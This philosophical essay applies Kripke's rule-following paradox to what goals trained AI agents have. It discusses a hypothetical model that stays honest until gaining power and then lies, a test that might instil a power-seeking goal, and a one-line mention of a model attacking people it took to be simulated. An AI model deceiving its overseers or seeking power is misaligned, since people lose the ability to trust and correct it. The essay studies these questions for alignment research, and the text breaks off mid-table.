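Kripke argues that we can't identify a machine as a multiplier by saying it would always give the product if it never malfunctioned, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do. Burgess considers this the most important point in the whole discussion. Physics can describe a gear sticking or a wire melting, but it doesn't classify either event as a breakdown. A commenter on Feser's post gives the example of a fuse, which is designed to blow. The physical facts may settle whether a machine is malfunctioning if it is a multiplier, and whether it is malfunctioning if it is a nultiplier, but not which of the two it is.

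With ordinary machines, we can ask the designer which function the machine is meant to compute. Kripke therefore imagines a computer that fell from the sky and has no designer. *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* argues that even a designer can't settle the question, because the skeptic can ask which function the designer had in mind. A trained network is somewhere between a calculator and the computer from the sky. Its engineers intended something when they chose the game and the reward, but they didn't write the program the network ended up running.

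Several commenters on Feser's post object that anyone who understands a circuit can predict what it will do with new inputs. They are right, and this answers a skeptic who doubts what the output will be. But we can predict the outputs without knowing which ones are mistakes or what the inputs and outputs stand for. One commenter describes a circuit that receives 0101 and 1010 and produces 1111. It may have added 5 and 10 in binary to get 15, or it may have written a 1 wherever either input had a 1. We could find out which by trying other inputs. But if we swap which voltage stands for 0 and which for 1, the same circuit has turned 1010 and 0101 into 0000, and it seems to write a 1 only where both inputs have one. This last ambiguity hardly affects the corridor agent, because its outputs press buttons, and the agent moves right whatever we call the button.

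Philosophers disagree about whether Kripke's argument about machines succeeds. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual account of how physical systems compute functions, and argues that this account can answer Kripke without circular reasoning. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) sides with Kripke, and argues that a thing's physical properties alone never make it follow a logical or mathematical rule.

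### Coins and quoins

The argument extends to goals because a desire, like a word, fits some cases and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting a particular brand of cigar. Smoking that brand satisfies the desire and smoking another doesn't, so the skeptic can ask what fact about the smoker makes this so.

Suppose "quoin" means the coin in any corridor shorter than 57 steps and the left-hand wall in any other corridor. If every training corridor was shorter than 57 steps, the corridor agent's training record fits both wanting coins and wanting quoins.

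Even after a separating test, the skeptic can claim that the agent wants quoins. If the investigator puts the agent in a 60-step corridor and it runs right and takes the coin, the skeptic can say that it made a mistake, as a person who meant quus would have made a mistake by answering 125.

| What the agent does in a 60-step corridor | If its goal is the coin | If its goal is the quoin |
|---|---|---|
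| Takes the coin | Success | Mistake |
| Goes to the left-hand wall | Mistake | Success |

Either result is compatible with either goal, so the test distinguishes the two goals only if the investigator assumes that the agent did what it was trying to do.

That assumption is usually reasonable. If the agent turns left without trouble in other corridors and nothing unusual happened in this one, the skeptic has no explanation of why a quoin-seeker would have gone right. But the investigator is then choosing a goal because it explains the behavior better, which goes beyond reporting the behavior.

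Nobody will seriously propose that an agent wants quoins, but more realistic cases have the same structure. Kripke's skeptic also considers people who make systematic errors, such as someone who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. This person may be adding badly or correctly computing something else. Similarly, the agent that takes coins only in bright corridors may be pursuing coins badly or successfully pursuing something else.

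### What changes when the policy is finite

Kripke's argument depends on there being infinitely many sums. However many sums a person could work in a lifetime, some other function gives the same answers as addition on all of them and a different answer on some further sum.

A network with fixed weights and a limited input is different, because its policy is a finite table that covers every possible input. Suppose the corridor agent sees only its current screen, which has 64 by 64 pixels, each with three color values from 0 to 255. There are then about 10^29,592 possible screens, and the table includes every corridor the agent could see. A language model that accepts up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5,000 possible prompts, so its table is finite too.

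The infinity partly returns when a model can write notes to a file and read them back, because the input to the whole task may then be unlimited even though the input to each step is limited. In the same way, a person with enough paper can add numbers too long to remember.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses the same distinction. A general theorem about computation shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of this kind. Agarwal notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models with a fixed input length and finite numerical precision. The obstacle for those models is time, because checking such a property across all of a network's inputs is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

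Agarwal also proves a limit on testing. The example is a machine that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever x is greater than a threshold θ. The machine counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Machines with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically unless x falls between those two values. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, so 99 tests leave one of at least 0.01. If the cutoff for alignment lies inside that gap, an aligned machine and a misaligned one can give the same output on every test.

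However, anyone who can read θ off the machine does not need tests. Agarwal's example also assumes that alignment depends only on what the machine outputs for each x, so it is a result about inferring a policy from a record. Kripke's challenge remains even when the whole policy is known.

An eight-bit adder can store only the numbers from 0 to 255, so it keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 256, and its answer to 200 + 100 is 44. Anyone could print its complete table of 65,536 rows, but the table wouldn't show whether 44 is a mistake. The answer is wrong if the device is for ordinary addition, and correct if it is for arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. We can look up the adder's purpose in its manual, but nobody has written a manual for the corridor agent's own goal.

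A finite policy also doesn't limit what a goal can be about. A real coin and a perfect imitation would produce the same screen, so the agent would treat them alike. It might still want only real coins and be fooled by the imitation, just as a collector who wants a genuine Vermeer can buy a forgery.

### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to criticize how researchers evaluate language models. They argue that if finite use never establishes a rule, then neither does success on a finite set of new examples, even if those examples were chosen to differ from the training data.

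They trained six models to add, each on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted only if every digit was right. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage correct after training on sums written as ordinary text. The second is for a version with extra numerical structure. In that version, the three smallest models received an encoding of each number's value in place of the written number and produced the answer digit by digit. The others received such an encoding in addition to the text.

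| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 58.3 | 0.0 / 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 59.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 / 99.3 | 15.9 / 59.3 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 / 97.7 | 0.1 / 26.7 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 / 98.5 | 0.0 / 73.4 | 0.0 / 10.4 |
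| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 / 99.1 | 13.6 / 33.6 | 2.3 / 8.2 |

The best result on the longest numbers was 34.2 percent correct. Qwen3-0.6B reached it when given labels showing each digit's column, even though the labels contain no instructions for carrying.

These figures are good evidence that the models had not learned to add numbers of arbitrary length. All six models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that using tools or training on the intermediate steps might extend the range. But the collapse is an ordinary finding about the models' policies. It lends no special support to Kripke, because his skeptic's argument would apply equally to a model that scored 100 percent at every length anyone tried.

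The scoring also assumes that the model is following the rule for addition, which Kripke's skeptic disputes. A wrong sum counts as an error because the researchers were testing addition. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can carry out the procedure. A low score could therefore come from a model that has the right procedure but loses track of the digits, or from one that never had the procedure.

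The researchers learned more by checking the models' written steps. In another experiment, they gave larger models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 answers came with correct steps. With 35-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 39 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 percent to zero. So even when a model has the rule and gives the right answer, it may not have reached that answer by following the rule.

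Barman and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can state a general formula and whether it can apply it. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 word problems. When it applied its own formulas to similar problems with new numbers, it solved 181 of the 191, but it solved only 90 when the numbers were much harder. Such tests help locate a failure, but they are finite too, so by Barman and colleagues' own argument they cannot establish that a model has a rule.

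### Is alignment provably impossible?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), a Scientific American article that summarizes a proof published in *AI & Society*. Arvan compares two functions a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence available before that date fits both. He argues that, because there are infinitely many such functions, neither safety tests nor research into a model's internal workings can reliably show that it is aligned, and that trying to align it is "a fool's errand".

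That date has passed, which rules out one function but none of those with later dates. Arvan is right that no finite set of tests rules out every alternative. But lying after a certain date is a difference in behavior, so this example concerns underdetermination and does not depend on the more radical part of Kripke's argument.

A model with a limited input has a finite policy, because it can receive only a finite number of prompts, though Arvan describes them as uncountably many. If the model's weights are fixed, it can start lying on a certain date only if something in them responds to signs of the date. Such a mechanism may be very hard to find, but it is a definite thing to look for.

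The full argument also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because misaligned functions so heavily outnumber aligned ones. This doesn't follow from the numbers alone. Suppose we start 90 percent confident that a model will always tell the truth. We divide the other 10 percent among models that start lying on a particular day, with half of it on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on forever. After ten honest days, infinitely many of the lying models are still possible, but their combined probability is only about 0.01 percent. Different starting probabilities would give a different answer. For example, ten honest days would do little to reassure someone who expected the lying to begin when the model gained power. That disagreement is about the starting probabilities, and the infinite number of alternatives doesn't settle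 it.

The argument also seems to prove too much. The record of a friend who has always kept promises fits "keeps promises" and "keeps promises until January 1, 2030" equally well. If that showed that we cannot reliably know what a language model has learned, it would also show that we cannot reliably know what other people mean or intend. Yet we know this often enough to lend them money and leave our children with them. So either the argument fails, or it uses "reliably" in a stricter sense than we need in practice.

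In a partial reply, Arvan accepts the comparison with people and says that we can adequately align AI only in the way we align one another, through police, the military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. On this view, we built these institutions because we never had proof of other people's intentions.

This is a sensible reason for having safeguards that don't depend on knowing a model's goal, but a weak defense of the proof. Deterrence works only on someone who will keep responding to it, and "responds to punishment until January 1, 2030" fits the evidence as well as "responds to punishment" does. Police would also be least useful in Arvan's example, where the model starts lying once it has power over humanity. A better reply might be that people resemble one another in their brains, upbringing and limited power, which gives us a reason to trust them that we don't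 have for AI. But that is evidence about how people and AI systems differ, to be weighed like any other evidence, and it would not strengthen the impossibility proof.

### Shared practice instead of proof

Wittgenstein's later work has also inspired a more practical approach to alignment, which starts from the observation that people face an alignment problem with one another. No instruction fully determines how it should be carried out. People mostly carry out instructions in similar ways because they have had similar training and share much of their psychology, social life and culture.

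Suppose someone tells a machine to pack oranges into as little space as possible, and it crushes them. The programmer can forbid crushing, but the machine may then do something else that nobody thought to forbid. Listing everything the programmer cares about has the same weakness, since the machine may sacrifice anything missing from the list. More careful programming helps, and some programs can be proven to meet a specification, but current AI systems are too complex for such proofs. The Wittgensteinian suggestion is to rely more on showing the machine how many different people carry out such instructions in ordinary settings.

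This could well produce machines that pack oranges properly, but it is deliberately an account of performance and sets aside the question of what goals a machine has. More varied examples rule out more candidate goals, as moving the coin in a few training levels did for Langosco and colleagues' agents. But the examples are still finite, and the goal of a machine trained on them may be for the oranges to arrive whole or for its packing to look right to whoever checks it.

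## Whether counterfactual behavior can answer the challenge

Kripke's skeptic asks for a fact that makes one description of the agent's goal correct and its rivals wrong. A natural candidate is what the agent would do in situations it has never met. Such facts hold whether or not anyone checks them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and before anyone builds a 60-step corridor, there is already a fact about what the corridor agent would do in one.

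Philosophers call this approach dispositionalism. On the simplest version, you mean addition by "plus" if you are disposed to answer with the sum. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that causal theories of meaning are also dispositional, because they equate the meaning of a mental symbol with whatever a person is disposed to apply it to.

For a network, the proposal is that it has goal G if it would pursue G across a specified range of situations it has not met. Call the range C. "Pursue" cannot mean "try to reach", because the definition would then use the idea of a goal to explain what having one is. A success rate can stand in for it:

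S(G, C) = (situations in C where the network would reach G) ÷ (situations in C where G is within reach)

The network has goal G relative to a set of situations C if it achieves G in a high share of them, say at least 95 percent, and achieves rival goals in a much lower share. The hard parts are choosing C and interpreting the situations where the network fails to achieve G.

### Finite dispositions

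Kripke's first objection is that a person's dispositions are finite, because nobody is disposed to answer a sum whose numbers would take longer than a lifetime to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the skeptic can redefine quus to agree with addition on every sum you are disposed to answer and to give 5 for the rest, so your dispositions fit both functions.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover endless cases. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answered in 2015 that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with the same physical make-up it has now, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen, but nobody concludes from this that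 she has the potential to become world chess champion.

Boghossian had criticized Kripke more strongly in 1989. He noted that physicists know how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with pressure without knowing everything else that would be true of such a gas. But he granted that some idealizations are unfair, such as one that lets a tortoise overtake a hare by making it much bigger and faster. He also granted that nobody has a systematic account of which idealizations to allow.

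A network with fixed weights and a limited input has a response to every input it can receive, so in that sense its dispositions don't run out. But its goal may extend further than its behavior. Suppose the game ends every episode after 1,000 steps. If the coin is at the end of a corridor ten million steps long, the agent can't reach it, so the success rate excludes that corridor. It still seems fair to ask whether the agent is trying to reach that coin.

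Jared Warren proposed a way to extend dispositions to such cases. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) explains his proposal with long sums. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him.) Asked for 1,091 + 2,906, you would work through the columns and arrive at 3,997. You have no disposition to arrive at the sum of numbers so long that you would die before finishing. But for each column taken alone, you are still disposed to add the digits and whatever you carried, write one digit down and carry the rest. Warren calls these linked dispositions, taken together, a composite disposition to give the sum.

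This applies well to the corridor agent. On each screen it is disposed to take one more step to the right, and the game then shows the next screen. Ten million of these dispositions, exercised in order, take it to the coin.

With sums, the linking is a weak point because someone could link the same small steps differently, dropping the carry after the thousandth column, and get a function like quus. Blackburn spoke of repeating the procedures a person is disposed to use, and the Encyclopedia makes the related objection that using a procedure is already following a rule. In the corridor, the game's program links the steps, so nobody has to assume that the agent follows a rule.

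Composite dispositions exist only where the small steps stay reliable. Barman and colleagues' models mostly failed on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training, so they seem to have had no reliable steps to link. The steps that take the corridor agent to a coin at the far end also take it to the right-hand end, so linking them extends a goal to longer corridors but does not help determine whether that goal is the coin or the right-hand end.

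### Dispositions to make mistakes

Kripke's second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", that answer is correct. Boghossian's example is someone who applies "horse" to horses and, on a dark enough night, to a horsey-looking cow. On the simple dispositional theory, the word means "horse or cow", which is the disjunction problem again. Defining a goal as whatever the agent would reach has the same flaw, because it counts outcomes the agent would reach by mistake as part of the goal.

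A community could correct one person who forgets to carry, but its dispositions cannot reveal a mistake that everyone makes. Boghossian raises this objection to using what others do as the standard. He argues that if a cow on a dark night can fool one person, it can fool 17,000 people just like that person.

An investigator could apply the same idea to networks by training a thousand agents on one game from different random starts and counting an agent's behavior as an error when it differs from the majority's. This would catch rare deviations. But Langosco and colleagues' agents mostly ran past the coin when it was moved, so this standard would count going back for the coin as an error. The agents also have no influence on one another, so it is hard to see how the majority's behavior could determine what counts as failure for any one of them.

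### What the agent will do and what would be correct

Kripke's third objection is that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact. If you mean addition by "plus", it follows that you should answer 125 to 68 + 57, but not that you will, because you may be tired or careless. Kripke wrote, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

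How much this matters for a network depends on how much the "should" requires. In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland separates two challenges that philosophers often run together. The first concerns the meaning of words. People usually use words intentionally, so whatever gives a word its meaning has to guide the speaker and make the use reasonable from the speaker's point of view, which dispositions don't do. The second concerns what mental states represent. Guidance isn't required there, because acting intentionally already requires states that represent things. A network's goal seems closer to a mental state than to a word, so the corridor agent needs no reason, from its own point of view, for running right.

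The remaining demand is modest, that some outcomes count as failures. Boghossian describes how a dispositional theory might meet it. The theory would base meaning only on dispositions with some property M and treat the others as possible dispositions to err. But it must describe M without mentioning meanings. For a network, choosing M amounts to choosing the range C, which must be described without mentioning the network's goal.

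### Ideal conditions

The usual suggestion is to count only the dispositions a person has in ideal conditions, where nothing misleads them. Calling a cow "horse" on a dark night is then an error because the person wouldn't do it in daylight.

Boghossian argues that nobody can describe conditions that exclude every mistake without using ideas like meaning or belief. What people think they see depends on what else they believe. Someone may take a currawong for a magpie because he believes magpies look like that, or because he trusts the Pope about everything and the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many beliefs could cause this mistake. To exclude them all, one has to say what it is to have each belief, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

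The same obstacle arises with language models. Claude Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. To find out what it would do if it were not mistaken about who is real, an investigator must first determine who it believes is real.

*Information and Content* gives a simpler example. Looking through a microscope is a bad way to tell whether an aardvark is in the room, but it is necessary for spotting a paramecium, a single-celled creature. So one has to know what a thought is about before one can say which conditions are ideal for it.

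Fodor made a related objection to theories that appeal to normal conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a state might mean one thing under one set of conditions and something else under another, and something other than meaning would have to determine which set is normal. Suppose, for example, that half of the corridor agent's training corridors were bright and half were dark, with the coin always at the right-hand end. After training, the agent goes to the coin in any bright corridor and runs past it to the right-hand end in any dark one.

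| Shifts counted as normal | Goal | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Coin moved, light on | The coin | Running past coins in the dark |
| Coin moved, light off | The right-hand end | Turning aside for coins in the light |
| Coin moved, light on or off | The coin in the light, the right-hand end in the dark | None |

If C holds 1,000 corridors with moved coins and 960 are bright, the coin has a success rate of 96 percent and is the agent's goal. If 960 are dark, the right-hand end has that rate and is the goal instead. If 500 are bright and 500 are dark, each has a rate of 50 percent, well below the 95 percent threshold.

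We can't say whether the light should be on under ideal conditions without first assuming what the agent's goal is. The agent's need to see the coin is a reason to have the light on only if its goal is the coin. If its goal is the right-hand end, the dark is better because a brightly lit coin is a distraction.

### Defining "normal" without the goal

Warren tries to pick out the right dispositions without this circularity. On his theory, you mean addition by "plus" if you give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if you tend to return to the same answer when you check and recheck. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with your general mental functioning. Warren determines what counts as interference by appealing to the circumstances in which human mental mechanisms evolved and developed, so alcohol counts but oxygen doesn't.

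The corridor agent's behavior is regular and repeatable whether the corridor is bright or dark. Training plays the role of evolution for the agent, and it was half bright and half dark, so Warren's conditions don't settle which goal the agent has.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, argues that rechecking doesn't exclude functions like quus either. Suppose someone answers 125 every time she is asked for 68 + 57. Another function gives 5 on every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth and so on) and the sum on the others. Her answers conflict with it on 25 percent of the first 100 attempts but only about 8 percent of the first million, and the share keeps falling toward zero, so this function also passes Warren's test. Addition fits her answers better, because it matches all of them. But most people slip now and then, and some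 strange function will fit a record with slips in it perfectly, though addition does not.

Warren also admits that errors can occur in normal situations. Berg asks what standard makes them errors if a person's dispositions in those situations set the standard. The answer for occasional slips seems to be that the large majority of responses can set a standard that the slips fail to meet. This doesn't work for a systematic mistake, because there is no such majority.

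Berg also raises an objection about words for things that don't exist. Nobody has ever applied "unicorn" to a unicorn, yet the word means something different from "dragon". Similarly, if no situation in C puts G within reach, the success rate is zero divided by zero, so it can't distinguish G from any other goal that is unreachable in C.

Guardo asks a more general question. You may be disposed to answer 125 when sober and something else when drunk, and you have both dispositions now, so why should the sober one determine what you mean? Replying that it gives the right answer already assumes that "plus" means addition. Guardo notes that researchers who identify stored knowledge with states of the neocortex can at least sketch why that part of the brain matters. A dispositional theory needs a similar explanation for the dispositions it favors.

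An investigator can sometimes find a reason to trust an agent's behavior in one condition over another without assuming what its goal is. Suppose the corridor agent also falls into pits in the dark. A pit keeps it from both the coin and the right-hand end, so falling in is a failure whichever of them is its goal. This suggests that the agent sees badly in the dark and that its behavior in the light is the better guide, which favors the coin. If the agent jumps over every pit in the dark and ignores only the coins, bad sight is a much weaker explanation for ignoring them.

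Henry Jackman's work supports looking at dispositions together in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Kripke's objections assume that each meaning rests on an individual disposition, and that theories based on all of a speaker's dispositions can survive the objections. But the pits help only because the two candidate goals agree about them, whereas for Armstrong and Mindermann's coin-hater, falling into a pit would be a success.

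### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence looks for the basic cause of a mental state among all its causes, instead of choosing the conditions in which only the right things cause it. In outline, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a state means A if:

- it is a law that As cause the state;
- anything else that causes the state does so only because As do, and not the other way round;
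- this dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of how the state came about.

*Information and Content* states the dependence as two conditionals. If As stopped causing the state, Bs would stop too, but if Bs stopped causing it, As would still cause it. For example, foxes (Bs) cause the "dog" state only because dogs (As) do.

To adapt this to goals, we can replace causing a state with pulling the agent. The agent's goal is A if the pull of B depends on the pull of A and not the reverse. In a corridor with the coin and the right-hand end apart, the possibilities are these:

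| If the coin lost its pull | If the right-hand end lost its pull | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would stop running to the end | It would still go to the coin | The coin |
| It would still run to the end | It would stop going to the coin | The right-hand end |
| It would still run to the end | It would still go to the coin | Neither alone |
| It would stop running to the end | It would stop going to the coin | Neither alone |

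This theory requires the dependence to hold now, which separates it from theories that rely on training history. An agent may have learned to run right only because coins lay there, much as Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate first. If the agent would still run right after losing any interest in coins, that history doesn't count. Langosco and colleagues' agents seem to be like this, so under this theory their goal would be something like getting to the right. The agent that behaves differently in light and dark probably belongs in the third row, with two pulls that don't depend on each other.

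The standard objections apply to the agent too. The coin attracts it only because the coin appears as a yellow patch on the screen. If yellow patches stopped attracting the agent, coins would stop attracting it too. But if someone painted the coins blue, they would stop attracting the agent while yellow patches still did. The theory therefore implies that the agent's goal is a yellow patch. An agent that recognized coins by several patterns would create the opposite problem. No pattern would be basic, because the agent could still recognize coins by the others, and the theory might yield no goal at all.

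Things that look exactly alike are also a problem for the theory. People once could not tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart and took both for jade, so neither could stop causing the thought of jade unless the other did. Similarly, a real coin and a perfect imitation attract the corridor agent equally, so neither one counts as the agent's goal under the theory.

Some causes also act directly on the brain or network, without going through the environment. An electrode could produce the "dog" state in someone's brain whether or not dogs ever do. Similarly, a researcher could make the agent run right in an empty corridor by overwriting numbers inside its network. That effect doesn't depend on coins, so strictly speaking the coin no longer satisfies the second condition.

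Critics also ask why foxes would cause the state only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this relies on the state's meaning, which the dependence was supposed to explain.

Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory faces the same difficulties as theories of ideal conditions. The corridor agent example supports this, because there are several ways to remove the coin's pull. An engineer could paint the coins another color, train the agent to avoid them, or disable whatever part of the network responds to yellow. The agent might still run right after one of these changes but not after another. We have to decide which change removes the coin's pull and nothing else, which is hard without a view about how the agent's interest in coins relates to its running right.

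### Settling the goal, moving the question or dropping it

The most optimistic verdict is that enough tests settle the goal. This is largely correct once everyone agrees on the range C, because the success rate is an ordinary fact that tests can estimate. If the coin has the highest rate on every range that anyone has a reason to propose, the investigator's choice of range hardly matters. The pits show that further tests can sometimes settle even a disagreement about the range.

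Guardo argues that when we appeal to ideal conditions, "we just move the difficulty to another level". In his example, someone whose brain had grown large enough for any sum might always give the sum, but that wouldn't make it a disposition she has now. Similarly, a diamond cup isn't fragile just because it would break after someone had turned it into glass. If she instead keeps her own brain and gets unlimited time, pencils and paper, the dispositions are hers, but some people would still make mistakes. A theorist could look for conditions that avoid both problems, but the only reason to prefer them to pencils and paper would be that they yield sums, and choosing them for that reason again means assuming that "plus" means addition.

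With networks, the difficulty becomes choosing the shifts and deciding what counts as an error, as in the bright and dark corridors. It can also be difficult to decide what counts as a changed goal, because some tests alter what they test. Philosophers give the example of a wire that is disposed to conduct electricity but loses that disposition as soon as a conductor touches it. Similarly, a long conversation meant to test whether a language model has the goal of gaining power might give it that goal. If the model then seeks power, the success rate is the same whether the conversation revealed the goal or created it.

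This second verdict fits most of the evidence, and it still allows progress beyond simply disagreeing about what the agent wants. People can give reasons for including dark corridors or leaving them out, and can check whether the choice affects the result.

A third view is that once the whole policy is fixed, no question about the model's goal remains. There would then be no real difference between "wants coins but sees badly in the dark" and "wants brightly lit coins". *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* defends a similar view of language. It accepts that there are no criteria of correctness for using words, denies that this makes communication impossible, and explains meaning by agreement in speakers' dispositions, or by the stability of an isolated speaker's dispositions. An investigator could likewise report how a network behaves, and how stably, without calling any of its behavior an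 error. Such a report might seem to cover everything that matters, since a deployed network with fixed weights can do harm only through what it does.

John McDowell and Barry Stroud also try to dissolve Kripke's problem, but by rejecting the demand to explain meaning in terms that don't already involve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one can still ask what makes some uses of a word correct. McDowell and Stroud's approach also seems less natural for the corridor agent, because nobody starts out understanding the agent the way people who share a language already understand one another.

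Further training is a harder test for the third verdict. Suppose two agents score each place and go to the one with the highest score. A place gets 1 point for holding the coin and 1.1 for being the right-hand end, so both agents run to the right-hand end wherever the coin lies. Their policies are identical, but each agent stores each of these two values as the product of two weights, and the weights differ between the agents.

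Both agents then get the same single training step, in an ordinary corridor with the coin at the right-hand end. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises the score of that end by increasing each weight by a tenth of the weight it is multiplied by.

| | Coin before | End before | Coin after | End after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1.1 × 1 = 1.1 | 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435 | 1.2 × 1.11 = 1.332 |
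| Agent 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 2.25 × 0.72 = 1.62 |

In a corridor with the coin in the middle, Agent 1 now goes to the coin, while Agent 2 still runs to the right-hand end. The example is artificial, but real networks can also compute the same function with different weights, and training changes the weights.

A defender of the third verdict can say that both agents had the right-hand end as their goal, and that training changed the goal of one. Guardo's diamond cup seems to support this, since what a thing would do after someone remade it is not a fact about it now. But both agents went through the same training step, and the results differed only because their weights already did. Whether or not that existing difference counts as a difference in goals, it matters to anyone who plans to train the agents further, and it can't be detected from their shared policy.

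The defender could widen the policy to include what each agent would do after further training. But enough training of the right kind could make either agent pursue almost anything, so someone would again have to choose a range, this time by deciding which training to include.

The effect of extra memory depends on how a device computes its answers. Take two versions of the eight-bit adder, both of which answer 44 to 200 + 100. One has eight identical columns, each of which adds two bits and a carry. The other looks up its answers in a stored list. With a ninth column, the first device answers 300. The second needs new entries in its list, and whoever writes them decides what they are. On Warren's approach, the two devices differ even though they give the same answers to every eight-bit sum, because only the first has small steps that can be linked into longer sums. That difference still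 doesn't make 44 a mistake, because an engineer who wanted arithmetic that wraps around could have built the same eight columns and discarded the last carry on purpose.

Adding a column changes the device, whereas a language model that is given a file for its notes keeps the same weights. The file is like Guardo's pencils and paper, so what the model would do with the file is a fact about the current model.

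Further training could help to separate the two descriptions of the agent that ignores coins in the dark. Suppose an engineer trains it in dark corridors that contain pits but no coins, rewarding it for each pit it clears. As its sight improved, we would expect it to start taking coins in the dark if it had wanted coins all along but saw badly there, and to keep ignoring them if it had wanted only brightly lit ones. If it did start taking them, someone could still say that the training gave it a new goal, but this would be hard to believe if only the weights that process the picture had changed.

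## Looking for the goal inside the network

When two goals fit everything a trained network would do, the next step is to look inside it. An engineer can read every weight and record every number the network computes, which nobody can do with a brain. Neander's theory already requires looking inside, because it depends on what a mechanism is causally sensitive to.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers try to read information from them, change them to see how the network's behavior changes, or work out the whole series of steps that leads to the output.

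### Reading a feature off the activations

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact about the input from a network's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. For the corridor agent, an investigator might record the activations on 1,000 screens, label each screen by whether it shows a coin, and look for a weighted sum of activations that is high only when the screen shows one. If the sum also distinguishes new screens with coins from those without, the activations carry information about coins.

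The probe has to be simple. The pixels on the screen also contain all the information about the coin, so a powerful enough probe could find coins without relying on anything the network computed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that restricting probes to simple functions avoids such trivial successes.

A simple probe still faces the disjunction problem. Suppose all 1,000 screens come from training corridors, where the coin always lay against the end wall, so a screen shows the coin exactly when it shows the wall. An investigator looking for a wall detector would label the screens the same way as one looking for a coin detector, and would end up with a probe with identical weights.

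Screens with the coin somewhere else can break this tie, even if the network never trained on them. But the investigator may then find that both the coin and the wall can be read from the network's activity, and a network can carry information that it never uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it.

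Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that correlation also doesn't account for error. If someone puts on glasses that flip the world left to right, their visual system carries as much information about where things are as before, but they reach to the wrong side. To call this a mistake, we have to consider how the rest of the system uses the information.

### Changing the activations

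An intervention changes some activations without changing the input. If the output then changes in the expected way, the network was using those activations.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a well-known network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. A probe could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. The researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a different piece on one square, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

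Interventions work best together with tests of what else activates the part of the network being changed. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a feature (a pattern of activation) that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Because it might have been a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks, the researchers checked that it activated most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge in conversations about anything, including fast food.

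An intervention can distinguish between two agents that behave identically. Suppose the earlier agent, which takes coins in the light and runs past them in the dark, goes to the coin if the coin's pull is greater than 0.5 and otherwise runs to the right-hand end. The network could compute the pull in two ways. In Agent A, the pull is the strength of a coin signal that fades in the dark. In Agent B, the coin signal is always strong, and the pull is that signal multiplied by a second signal for how light the corridor is.

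| In a dark corridor | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin signal | 0.2 | 1 |
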